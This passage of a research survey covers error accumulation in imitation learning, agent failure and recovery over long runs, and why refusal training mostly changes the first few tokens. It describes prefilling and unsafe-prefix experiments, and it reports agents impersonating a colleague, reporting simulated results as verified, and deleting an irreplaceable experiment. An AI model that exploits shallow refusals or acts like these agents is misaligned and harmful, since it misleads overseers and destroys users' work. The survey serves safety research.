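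The language result was less favourable. A small transformer had to complete strings of brackets so that every open bracket was closed in the right order. With the same number of training examples, regret clearly rose with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer strings need a more complex policy and so a larger $\Pi$. To check this, they measured complexity using the expert network's weights and found that it increased with length much more for brackets than for driving. Their explanation fits the theory, but the measure is indirect. Real writing may well get harder with length in the same way, and then sharing parameters would not be enough to keep regret from rising with length.

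### When the model cannot match the expert

Researchers call the assumption that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy realizability, and its failure misspecification. Misspecification is likely when a small model learns from a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how close a learner then gets to the best policy it could have chosen:

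$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(\pi,\pi^*) + \text{an error that shrinks as } N \text{ grows}$$

Ideally the approximation factor $C$ would be a small constant, but with log loss it can grow in proportion to the sequence length $T$. So when sequences are long enough, training can select a model far from the expert even when a very close one is available, and more data will not help.

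Jiang and colleagues illustrate the cause with an example. A model writes $T$ digits, each 0 or 1, and a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 controls its behaviour after every prompt. After a common prompt, it should choose each digit independently, with equal probability of 0 and 1. After a rare prompt, which has probability $1/T$, it should write only ones. With $\theta=0$, the model chooses digits with equal probability after every prompt, so it fails only on the rare prompts. With $\theta=1$, each digit is a one with probability 73% after a rare prompt and slightly more than 50% after a common one.

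When $T=100$, moving $\theta$ from 0 to 1 makes the correct answer to a rare prompt about $10^{16}$ times more likely. Its probability is still below one in a trillion, so in practice the model still fails. But the improvement lowers log loss by more than the change on common prompts raises it. On those prompts, the model now writes 52.5 ones on average instead of 50, a shift of half a standard deviation that stays about that large at any sequence length. Training therefore favors $\theta=1$ over $\theta=0$, even though $\theta=1$ is slightly wrong on almost every prompt and $\theta=0$ is wrong on only one in $T$.

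In this example, no error causes another, because earlier digits don't affect later ones. The growth with length comes entirely from the training objective. This problem is separate from the cascade in which one concession leads to the next, although a real model could have both.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that if training fits the token positions one after another, a different loss function cannot remove the linear factor in general. Their proof uses a class of models with separate parameters for each position, and the best model in it has an error of only $2^{-T}$. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee, but because an error that small is still almost zero after multiplying by $T$, it is weak evidence that the linear factor does much harm to real models.

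In principle, a learner can avoid the growth completely by using the $\rho$-estimator, which compares candidate models in pairs on whole sequences with a bounded score. Because the score is bounded, a few sequences that a model fits very badly can't dominate the result the way the rare prompts did above, and the approximation factor is constant. The method is hard to compute because it has to find a model that does well against every other candidate.

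Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for a simple class of models that predict tokens from fixed features, no efficient algorithm can make the factor constant, or even nearly constant, under a standard cryptographic assumption. But at least when there are only two possible tokens, a learner can reduce the factor to about $T/K$ by processing the sequence in blocks of $K$ tokens, though the running time rises steeply with $K$.

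Jiang and colleagues have since found an efficient algorithm for these two-token models whose factor is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. For 10,000 tokens, that means a factor of around 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. They also prove, under a standard assumption about hard computational problems, that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the class can do better in general.

The growth depends partly on how distance is measured. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between whole sequences, which log loss minimises. With this measure, the approximation factor stays close to 1 at any length, and the dependence on $T$ moves to the other error term, which more data can reduce. They therefore regard the linear factor as an artefact of the Hellinger distance.

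That is mathematically fair, but the KL guarantee can be too weak to be useful for safety. In Jiang and colleagues' example, even the best available model has a KL divergence of at least 0.31. That figure alone implies only that the model's probability of any given event, such as an unsafe answer, is within about 40 percentage points of the expert's. With $\theta=0$, the true difference is at most $1/T$, or one percentage point when $T=100$.

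### Measurements in generated text

Arora and colleagues provide early evidence of how much errors accumulate in practice. They gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue each one to a total length of up to 512 tokens. Another copy of GPT-2, with extra training on Wikipedia, served as the expert. The researchers compared the model's total error on its own text with the total expected if its error rate had stayed the same as on real text.

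The total error grew faster than the length, and Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic. But the effect was modest. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token, its total error was 61% above the level without accumulation, while the quadratic bound allows several hundred times that level. Choosing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities reduced the excess to 39%, and adding more randomness reduced it to 25%. The model was the same each time, so the way a system picks its tokens can affect accumulation as much as its training does.

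One weakness of the experiment is that the stand-in expert was not trained on GPT-2's often repetitive output either, so it may have evaluated that output poorly. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, report a similar problem with much stronger models, using Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers and a 4-billion-parameter model as the student. They compared the student's next-token predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after the teacher's reasoning. The difference grew as the reasoning got longer, but so did the same difference in the teacher's predictions.

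Some of that widening is probably harmless, since two valid solutions to the same problem will call for different next words. The widening shows that the student's states move away from the ones it trained on, which doesn't necessarily mean that its mistakes become more frequent. Training that included the teacher's corrections of the student's own mistakes improved the student by about 3% on average, which is better evidence that some of the drift does harm.

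### Which conditions plausibly hold for safety training

Nobody has proved these theorems for refusals, so applying them to safety training is an inference. The theory helps identify the conditions training must meet, but its bounds give no usable numbers for a real model. For simple linear policies, the squared distance from the expert scales with the number of parameters divided by the number of recordings. With 7 billion parameters and the roughly 90,000 safety prompts in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, that ratio is far too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

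Transformers easily meet the condition of shared parameters. The total loss is bounded if harm counts once per response, but not if an agent can do new harm at every step. The expert's randomness may matter less for refusals than for text in general. Refusals vary in wording, but if the example responses always decline clearly harmful requests, the decision to refuse is deterministic and the faster rates could apply to it. The examples are likely to disagree on borderline requests, especially if they come from several models.

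Realizability is harder to judge. A large model can probably represent a policy that declines clearly harmful requests, because that decision seems much simpler than most of what the model already does. A small model that is also trained to copy a larger one's reasoning may have to trade one goal off against the other. Jiang and colleagues' example suggests that training could improve the loss by making refusals of a rare kind of request far more likely, but still leave them too unlikely to ever appear.

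The theorems' weakest assumption is that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in training. The guarantees are averages over that distribution. Suppose a model departs from the expert on 0.1% of prompts, and one kind of harmful request makes up 0.01% of all prompts. The model could comply with every request of that kind and still meet the guarantee. A user looking for such a weakness will send those requests far more often than one time in 10,000.

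LeCun made a similar point in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, saying that fine-tuning might cover 80% of the questions people ask, but that the prompts used in training are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. This argument doesn't assume that errors are independent or depend on the length of the output, and it seems a better reason to worry about safety than the exponential formula.

Examples of refusals also cover few of the states that can arise later in a response. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues relies on the first departure from the expert being rare, so it holds even if the learner has not learned what to do after one. If a long conversation or a tool result brings the model to a state unlike any in its safety examples, its behaviour there depends on how well it generalises from the rest of its training, which can only be determined by measurement.

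## Error, recovery and failure in long agent runs

The most detailed measurements of how errors spread come from agent runs, where a program can often check the result. The errors are failures of competence, such as losing count, editing the wrong file or misreading a web page. They show how a mistake affects later steps in a long run and how often an agent recovers. They don't measure safety, because an agent can fail a coding task without harming anyone or pass one after doing serious damage.

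*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each report would have made sense if the message had reached Alex. Two tool results contained evidence that it hadn't, but the agent never acted on them.

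### Hazard and survival

Let $\lambda_t$ be the hazard at step $t$, the probability that a run first fails at that step if it has not failed before. Survival, $S_N$, is the probability that a run gets through $N$ steps without failing. A surviving run has to get past every step in turn, so

$$S_N = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_N)$$

LeCun's formula is the simplest case, with the same chance of error at every step and no recovery. An agent that gets each step right with probability 99% has a $0.99^N$ chance of completing $N$ steps without error, which falls below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it takes 693 steps.

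*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and an agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the hazard is constant, this is the agent's half-life. The horizon for 80% success is then about a third as long, and each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. An agent with a half-life of eight hours would finish 80% of tasks that take about two and a half hours and 99% of tasks that take about seven minutes.

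The hazard on a given task may rise or fall during a run, and pooling tasks of different difficulty can hide which is happening. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and has a 10% hazard at every step on the other half. The pooled hazard starts at 5%. After 20 steps, only about 12% of the hard runs are still going, and the pooled hazard is down to about 1%. It fell because most of the hard runs had ended, even though the agent was no more reliable on any task.

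### Adding recovery

Wang, Wen and colleagues allow for recovery with a model of three states. A run starts clean. At each step, an error enters with probability $q$, and the run becomes contaminated. A contaminated run can still succeed. At each step it returns to clean with probability $r$, fails irreversibly with probability $b$, or stays contaminated. Write $c_t$, $x_t$ and $f_t$ for the shares of runs that are clean, contaminated and failed after $t$ steps. The next step changes these shares to

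$$\begin{aligned} c_{t+1} &= (1-q)\,c_t + r\,x_t \\ x_{t+1} &= q\,c_t + (1-r-b)\,x_t \\ f_{t+1} &= f_t + b\,x_t \end{aligned}$$

Recoverability, in the earlier theory, assumed that an expert takes over after the mistake. Here $r$ describes what the agent does by itself.

In a run of 1,000 steps with $q=0.001$ and $b=0.05$, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. Without recovery, a contaminated run lasts 20 steps on average before it fails, so almost every error leads to failure by the end, and 62.5% of runs fail. With $r=0.45$, recovery is nine times as likely as failure at each contaminated step, so only one error in ten leads to failure, and the share of failed runs drops to about 9.5%.

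In general, the share of errors that end in failure is $b/(r+b)$. When errors are rare and contamination is short compared with the run, this gives a simple approximation:

$$P(\text{failure within } N \text{ steps}) \approx 1-\exp\left(-Nq\cdot\frac{b}{r+b}\right)$$

The table gives exact results for the same $q$, $b$ and number of steps.

| Recovery probability per contaminated step, $r$ | Share of errors that end in recovery | Runs that fail within 1,000 steps |
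|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 62.5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 38.9% |
| 0.15 | 75% | 22.0% |
| 0.45 | 90% | 9.5% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 4.9% |

The chance that a clean run goes wrong is the same in every row. To cut the failure rate from 62.5% to 9.5% by avoiding errors alone, the agent would have to make them about a tenth as often. The first improvements in recovery help the most. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.05 prevents more failures than raising it from 0.05 to 0.15.

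The outcome depends mainly on the ratio of the recovery rate $r$ to the failure rate $b$, so slowing failure works about as well as speeding up recovery. For example, an agent that needs permission before it deletes files has a smaller $b$, so it has more steps in which to notice that it was about to delete the wrong ones.

### Does success decline geometrically?

After a short initial delay, survival in the three-state model shrinks by nearly the same proportion at every step, a pattern called geometric decline. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) looked for this pattern in 10,664 trajectories from nine models on four artificial tasks: keeping account balances, tracking a variable through a series of assignments, applying a sequence of edits to a short string, and following a hidden chain by using a tool to reveal one link at a time. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task,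 Mittal compared the fit of a geometric curve, a straight line and a sudden drop. The geometric curve fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success stayed near perfect up to some length and then fell sharply.

The chain task most resembles agent work, but a constant hazard fits its results less well. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two and four links, 87% of the time on eight and 13% on sixteen. With a constant hazard, 87% success at eight links would imply 76% at sixteen. None of the nine models exceeded 33% at sixteen links, though several were small and all are now old.

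Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But the average includes runs that had already gone wrong. In the three-state model, accuracy can fall even if $q$, $r$ and $b$ never change, because more runs are contaminated later on. Evidence of a rising hazard would have to come from runs that were still clean. Mittal's projections to well-known agent benchmarks are also unreliable. Mittal projects 42% success on an eight-step task from a per-step reliability of 0.61, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%.

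Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten models with freely available weights on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need:

| Human time | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| More than 2 hours | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that, as tasks get longer, success rates fall faster than they would if errors were independent. Their clearest example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They treat tasks in the third group as four times as long, so the success rate would be $0.758^4$, or 33%, if errors were independent. The actual rate was 22%. Mistral Nemo also did worse than predicted on tasks in the second group.

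The same calculation for all ten models on the third group gives a different result. Eight did better than independence predicts, including Mistral Nemo, and Mistral Small did more than twice as well as predicted. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain this. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, for an average of 75%. If every task becomes four times as long, applying independence to each type of task separately predicts an average of 53%, while applying it to the 75% average predicts only 32%.

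Khanal and colleagues attribute the steeper declines to errors clustering, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But clustering alone would leave more runs free of errors, which is also why clustering weakens LeCun's argument. A steeper decline requires something else, such as more errors per step on longer tasks or a lower chance of recovery. Some of their figures suggest the longer tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing even the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and in 25% on the longest. Those runs had relatively little time to accumulate errors.

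The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. From the shortest group of tasks to the longest, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

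Counting the steps an agent took creates another problem, because mistakes make runs longer. An agent may, for example, repeat a failing command for 50 steps. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, failed runs by two coding agents were on average between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, avoid this problem by counting the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Even by this measure, the length at which agents fail depends heavily on the kind of task. A simulated robot may reliably move one block but fail completely when a task has three steps, while agents that browse the web can cope with similar numbers of steps.

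No single hazard per step could therefore predict an agent's success on every kind of long task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

### Two ways for an error to spread

An error can spread because later steps build on it. In Serval's ledger experiment, the model went on counting correctly from a wrong number, so every later total was wrong. An error can also make new errors more likely. A test that checks only the final result can't distinguish these two effects.

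Sinha and colleagues designed their long sum to isolate the second effect. The model has a list that assigns a number to each of many common words. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers mark a turn as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so they don't count inherited errors again. Accuracy still fell as the number of turns grew. Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models they tested without reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

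To find out why accuracy falls over a long run, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, which shows that length alone reduced their accuracy. They did worse still when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

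Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer, whereas ordinary next-token training rewards a likely continuation. Or the models may benefit because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history, so they work out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason, which fits the second explanation. Asking those models to check their own answers helped less.

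Mittal's results are a reason for caution about removing history as a general remedy. When Mittal shortened the history but kept the number of steps the same, success fell faster with length. The models may have lost intermediate work they still needed, whereas a running sum requires only the latest total.

In more realistic tasks, errors also tend to follow errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by models including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. The tasks were repairing software, working in a command-line terminal (which they call computer use) and analysing biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and the software and terminal runs also had a label for every step.

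| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Some of this gap probably comes from difficult tasks, which cause many errors even when one doesn't lead to another. Sinha and colleagues could rule that out because they chose the errors in the history themselves. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite another study that compared repeated runs of the same task by the same model. A tool call that departed from the usual sequence made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

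The step labels also show that an agent can stop making visible mistakes without recovering. If the rates in the table apply throughout a run, a streak of wrong steps lasts about 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. Yet most runs with a mistake went on to fail, and in 84.1% of failed runs the last step looked correct by itself. The agent's later steps were sensible but built on a situation that was already wrong, as with the 81 turns of waiting for Alex Turner.

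### How often agents recover

Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it contains a mistake but still solves the task. Of the runs with a mistake, only 30.5% recovered, and in 38.5% the agent never noticed the mistake. When agents did notice, it was usually because a tool had returned an error message. Without one, they caught their mistake in only about one run in seven. In about 43% of failed runs, the trouble built up gradually with no single turning point, so the annotators' notion of a first mistake doesn't fit every failure.

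Recovery differed greatly between the two main kinds of task. In software engineering, the agents' reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases, but they still solved the task 72% of the time. In computer use, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing software test shows that something is wrong, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal tasks provide less feedback, so an agent may know it has made a mistake but be unable to tell whether it has fixed it. The researchers describe the comparison as directional because it rests on smaller samples.

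In the three-state model, a recovery share of 72% is close to the third row of the earlier table, where 22% of runs fail. A recovery share of 19% falls between the first and second rows. If the feedback explanation is right, the same agent could have a high $r$ in one setting and a low $r$ in another.

Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. The error that led to failure typically occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, evidence in the run contradicted the error before the final failure, such as a search result that conflicted with an earlier claim. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. In one case, an agent noted that some distances were simulated and then reported the results as verified.

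Even when something flagged a problem, the response never fully removed it. A typical response changed the next action but not the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

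These findings have two weaknesses. Another language model did the annotation, and no one checked whether humans agreed with its labels. The sample also contains only failures, so it can show how recovery fails but not how often, because it leaves out the runs in which an agent noticed contradictory evidence and corrected its mistake.

Attempts at recovery can also do harm. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), models trained on longer runs persisted more when a task required recovery, but sometimes broke solutions that already worked. On one web-scraping task, the agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and introduced a new error while fixing it. On another task, a model trained on shorter runs succeeded in five of eight attempts, while one trained on runs up to twice as long succeeded in three.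 Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference, but the scraping runs show how a more persistent model could do worse. Training that makes an agent keep correcting itself may raise both $r$ and $q$.

### Agents that work for a day or more

The strongest agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They could not do this if they failed as quickly as the models in Mittal's chain task, and they would be very unlikely to do it at the error and recovery rates Rahman and colleagues measured. Suppose a day's work takes 1,000 steps. An error rate of 3% per step would produce about 30 errors, and an agent with a 72% chance of recovering from each would recover from all of them in fewer than one run in 10,000.

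Agents that succeed at this length must therefore make far fewer serious errors, recover from far more of them, or both. To finish 1,000 steps half the time, an agent without recovery could make only about one error every 1,400 steps. An agent that recovered from nine errors in ten could make about one every 140 steps and have the same success rate, so success rates alone would not distinguish the two.

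Some evidence suggests that error rates have fallen. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, with reasoning, could complete 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the models never corrected themselves, these results imply about one error in 10,000 additions for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These are simple sums, though, and an agent that repairs software can go wrong in many more ways.

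A system can also succeed by choosing among several runs, even if no single run recovers from its errors. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to judge finished runs and pick the best one. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. The method works well when each attempt has its own test environment, but discarding a bad attempt doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent or restore a customer's files it has deleted.

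Success on long tasks is weak evidence of safety. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. It then completed the task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. In their audit, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, none of which was necessary for the task. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk.

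The run with the deleted experiment never reached the failed state for the task, but it reached the failed state for safety as soon as the directory was deleted. The same agent can therefore have quite different values of $q$, $r$ and $b$ for the two kinds of failure, and a high recovery rate on coding errors doesn't imply a high one on unsafe behaviour.

Models are probably worse at recovering from safety errors than from coding errors. A coding agent gets an error message when its program crashes, but a model that has begun to help with a harmful request usually gets no such signal, and the user may well encourage it to continue. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks also rewards an agent for repairing a failed test, but it rewards abandoning a harmful course of action only if developers include that in the score.

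## Why refusal training mostly changes the first tokens

Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely from responses that refuse in the first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly over those first few tokens and much less afterwards. They called this shallow safety alignment, where alignment means the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful ones.

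The models in the paper almost always began their refusals with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a test set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An aligned version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

### Comparing aligned models with their base models

Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests, which a different model had written, and had both the aligned model and its base model predict every token of it. They then measured how far apart the two predictions were at each position $k$, using the KL divergence:

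$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. The result is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every token, and large if the aligned model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 near the start and about 0.5 later. For scale, suppose that only two tokens are possible and the aligned model gives one of them a probability of 95%. The divergence is about 1.8 if the base model gives that token 12%, and about 0.5 if the base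 model gives it 50%. The later change is smaller but not negligible.

Alignment training may also change the first tokens in a different way from later ones. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple linear adjustment to a base model's output reproduced most of the effect of alignment on roughly the first ten tokens, but less of its effect on later ones.

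KL divergence measures only the size of a difference. As Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) point out in the published version of their paper, it does not show whether the aligned model has become safer or less safe at a given position. In a separate test of behaviour, they supplied the first words of a refusal and let the base model continue. GPT-4 judged whether the results were harmful:

| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
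|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned models gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time with no opening supplied. So a few opening words made the base models almost as safe as the aligned ones, without any safety training. This is probably because the base models had learned from ordinary text that people who decline a request in writing rarely go on to fulfil it.

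Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. Write $h$ for a harmful response, $h_1$ for its first token and $h_{>1}$ for the rest. Then

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\cdot\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is 1. Such a model would pass any test that starts from the request alone, but it would complete every harmful answer that got past the first token. In the three-state model used earlier for agent runs, its error probability $q$ and recovery probability $r$ would both be zero.

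### The states that training leaves out

Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the training data. People who write example refusals for supervised fine-tuning normally decline straight away, because it would be unnatural to write half of a harmful answer and then refuse.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so in principle it could start a harmful response and learn to stop. But once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely starts one. If it did so once in every 10,000 responses to harmful requests, 100,000 responses would give it about ten chances to learn to stop.

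Preference training on fixed pairs of responses can expose the model to unsafe states, because the worse response may be a complete harmful answer. However, the model can satisfy the objective by making the opening of that answer less likely, and neither response shows how to recover once a harmful answer has begun.

This is a case of distribution shift. If the expert always refuses immediately, the training data contains no half-written harmful answers. How the model would continue such an answer therefore has no effect on the training loss, just as the learner's actions in the bad state have no effect on it in Janson's example.

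### Why later tokens produce small updates

Supervised training scores the model on every token of an example refusal, which can be long: one from Llama-2-7B-Chat runs to 325 tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why the later tokens might still have little effect.

Their argument starts from the base model's tendency to continue in the direction a response has taken, which they call autoregressive consistency. They assume that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives each next token in the training examples a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$. This assumption covers both harmful answers and refusals.

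Confident predictions are hard to change. A model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. With two possible tokens, a token's probability $p$ changes with its score at a rate of $p(1-p)$. That rate is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

Training adjusts the model's parameters according to the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Since a confident prediction barely responds to changes in the scores, it also barely responds to changes in the parameters behind them. For positions after $t_c$, Lyu and colleagues obtain the bound

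$$\left\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right\rVert<\frac{C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $C$ is a limit on how strongly the scores respond to the parameters. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the right-hand side is about $0.14\,C$, and if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, it is about $0.014\,C$.

The first update therefore changes mostly the early predictions. The later ones barely change, so the model is still confident in them at the next update, which again changes mostly the early ones. By the theorem, the later predictions remain within a chosen distance of the base model's after a fixed number of updates, if the learning rate is small enough. This holds for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training.

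The condition on the learning rate is restrictive because it requires smaller updates as their number grows, which limits in advance how far the parameters can move in total. The theorem therefore leaves open whether longer or more forceful training would change the later tokens.

The assumption of near-certainty is a bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the next token in refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. The average rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They argue that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings mean the same thing, and say the result supports a "soft" version of the assumption.

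At a probability of 0.5, however, the formula gives no useful limit, because its right-hand side is $2C$ and the gradient can never exceed about $1.4\,C$. Calculated directly for the loss used in next-token training, the gradient with respect to the scores always lies between $1-p$ and about $1.4(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. With an average probability of 0.5, the average gradient at a late token is at least a third of the largest possible gradient at an early one, and a long refusal has far more late tokens than early ones.

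The gradients from later tokens may matter little because they cancel out. Suppose half the example refusals continue with one phrase and half with another, and the base model already gives each phrase a probability of 50%. Each example pulls the model towards its own phrase, but on average the pulls cancel. This only requires the base model to predict the mix of wordings about right, even if it is unsure of the next word, which seems plausible for the later parts of a refusal.

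Both arguments allow for training later positions. If a training example contains a harmful opening followed by a refusal, the base model will assign that refusal a very low probability, and the gradient will be large. Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues used examples of this kind to train recovery. The small gradients therefore seem to be another consequence of the missing states, since the base model already assigns high probability to most of an ordinary refusal after its opening.

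### A similar argument for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model gets a score for a whole response and has no example to copy. For this setting, *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that position $t$ contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there changes $h_t$, the expected harm of a response given its first $t$ tokens. If the opening already determines whether a response will be harmful, $h_t$ stays constant from then on, and the later positions contribute nothing.

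Young's conclusion that standard training objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them, seems too strong. The opening determines whether a completion is harmful only if the model never abandons a harmful answer after starting it. If a model sometimes did so halfway through, the tokens at which it abandoned the answer would lower $h_t$, and training could reinforce them. Training would still have few opportunities to do this if the model rarely began a harmful answer.

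The analysis also suggests caution about the KL measurements. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so training that targets the opening also shifts later predictions. Young predicts that aligned models will differ from their base models at late positions but will be no more likely than the base models to return to a refusal there. If that is right, a divergence of 0.5 late in a response is not evidence of deeper safety.

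### The incomplete-learning account

Bach and colleagues describe the later positions as incompletely trained. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependence and influence every later prediction. The first reason doesn't fit transformers well, since the prediction at any position passes through the same number of layers and can draw directly on any earlier token. The second is more plausible, but positions share their parameters, so it doesn't follow that behaviour late in a response must go untrained.

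They also propose a formula for how deviations accumulate:

$$\text{Error}(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\varepsilon_i\cdot\text{Influence}(i\to t)$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at position $i$, rather than an error rate as before. The influence term measures how sensitive the prediction at position $t$ is to the model's internal state at position $i$.

Compounding is an assumption of this formula, not a result derived from it. None of the formula's terms can be negative, so it cannot represent recovery, in which a later step cancels an earlier deviation. It also does not relate the total to the probability of an unsafe completion, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound relates an error rate to an expected cost.

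This measure also counts intended changes as error. Safety training is supposed to move a model away from its base model, so a strong tendency to refuse at the first token increases the measured error at later positions. A base model with no safety training has zero error at every position.

During generation, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model rated more highly than the aligned model did. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to continue from a short unsafe prefix, the change cut the rate of harmful completions from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most general benchmark scores changed by about a point or less.

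The intervention amplifies whatever difference alignment has made, so its success suggests that alignment still shifted the model towards safe text after the prefix, but too weakly to produce a safe completion without the intervention. This is some evidence against Young's prediction, but it isn't conclusive, because the prefix was only four tokens long and the intervention raised the KL divergence to between 6 and 10, enough to change the text in many other ways.

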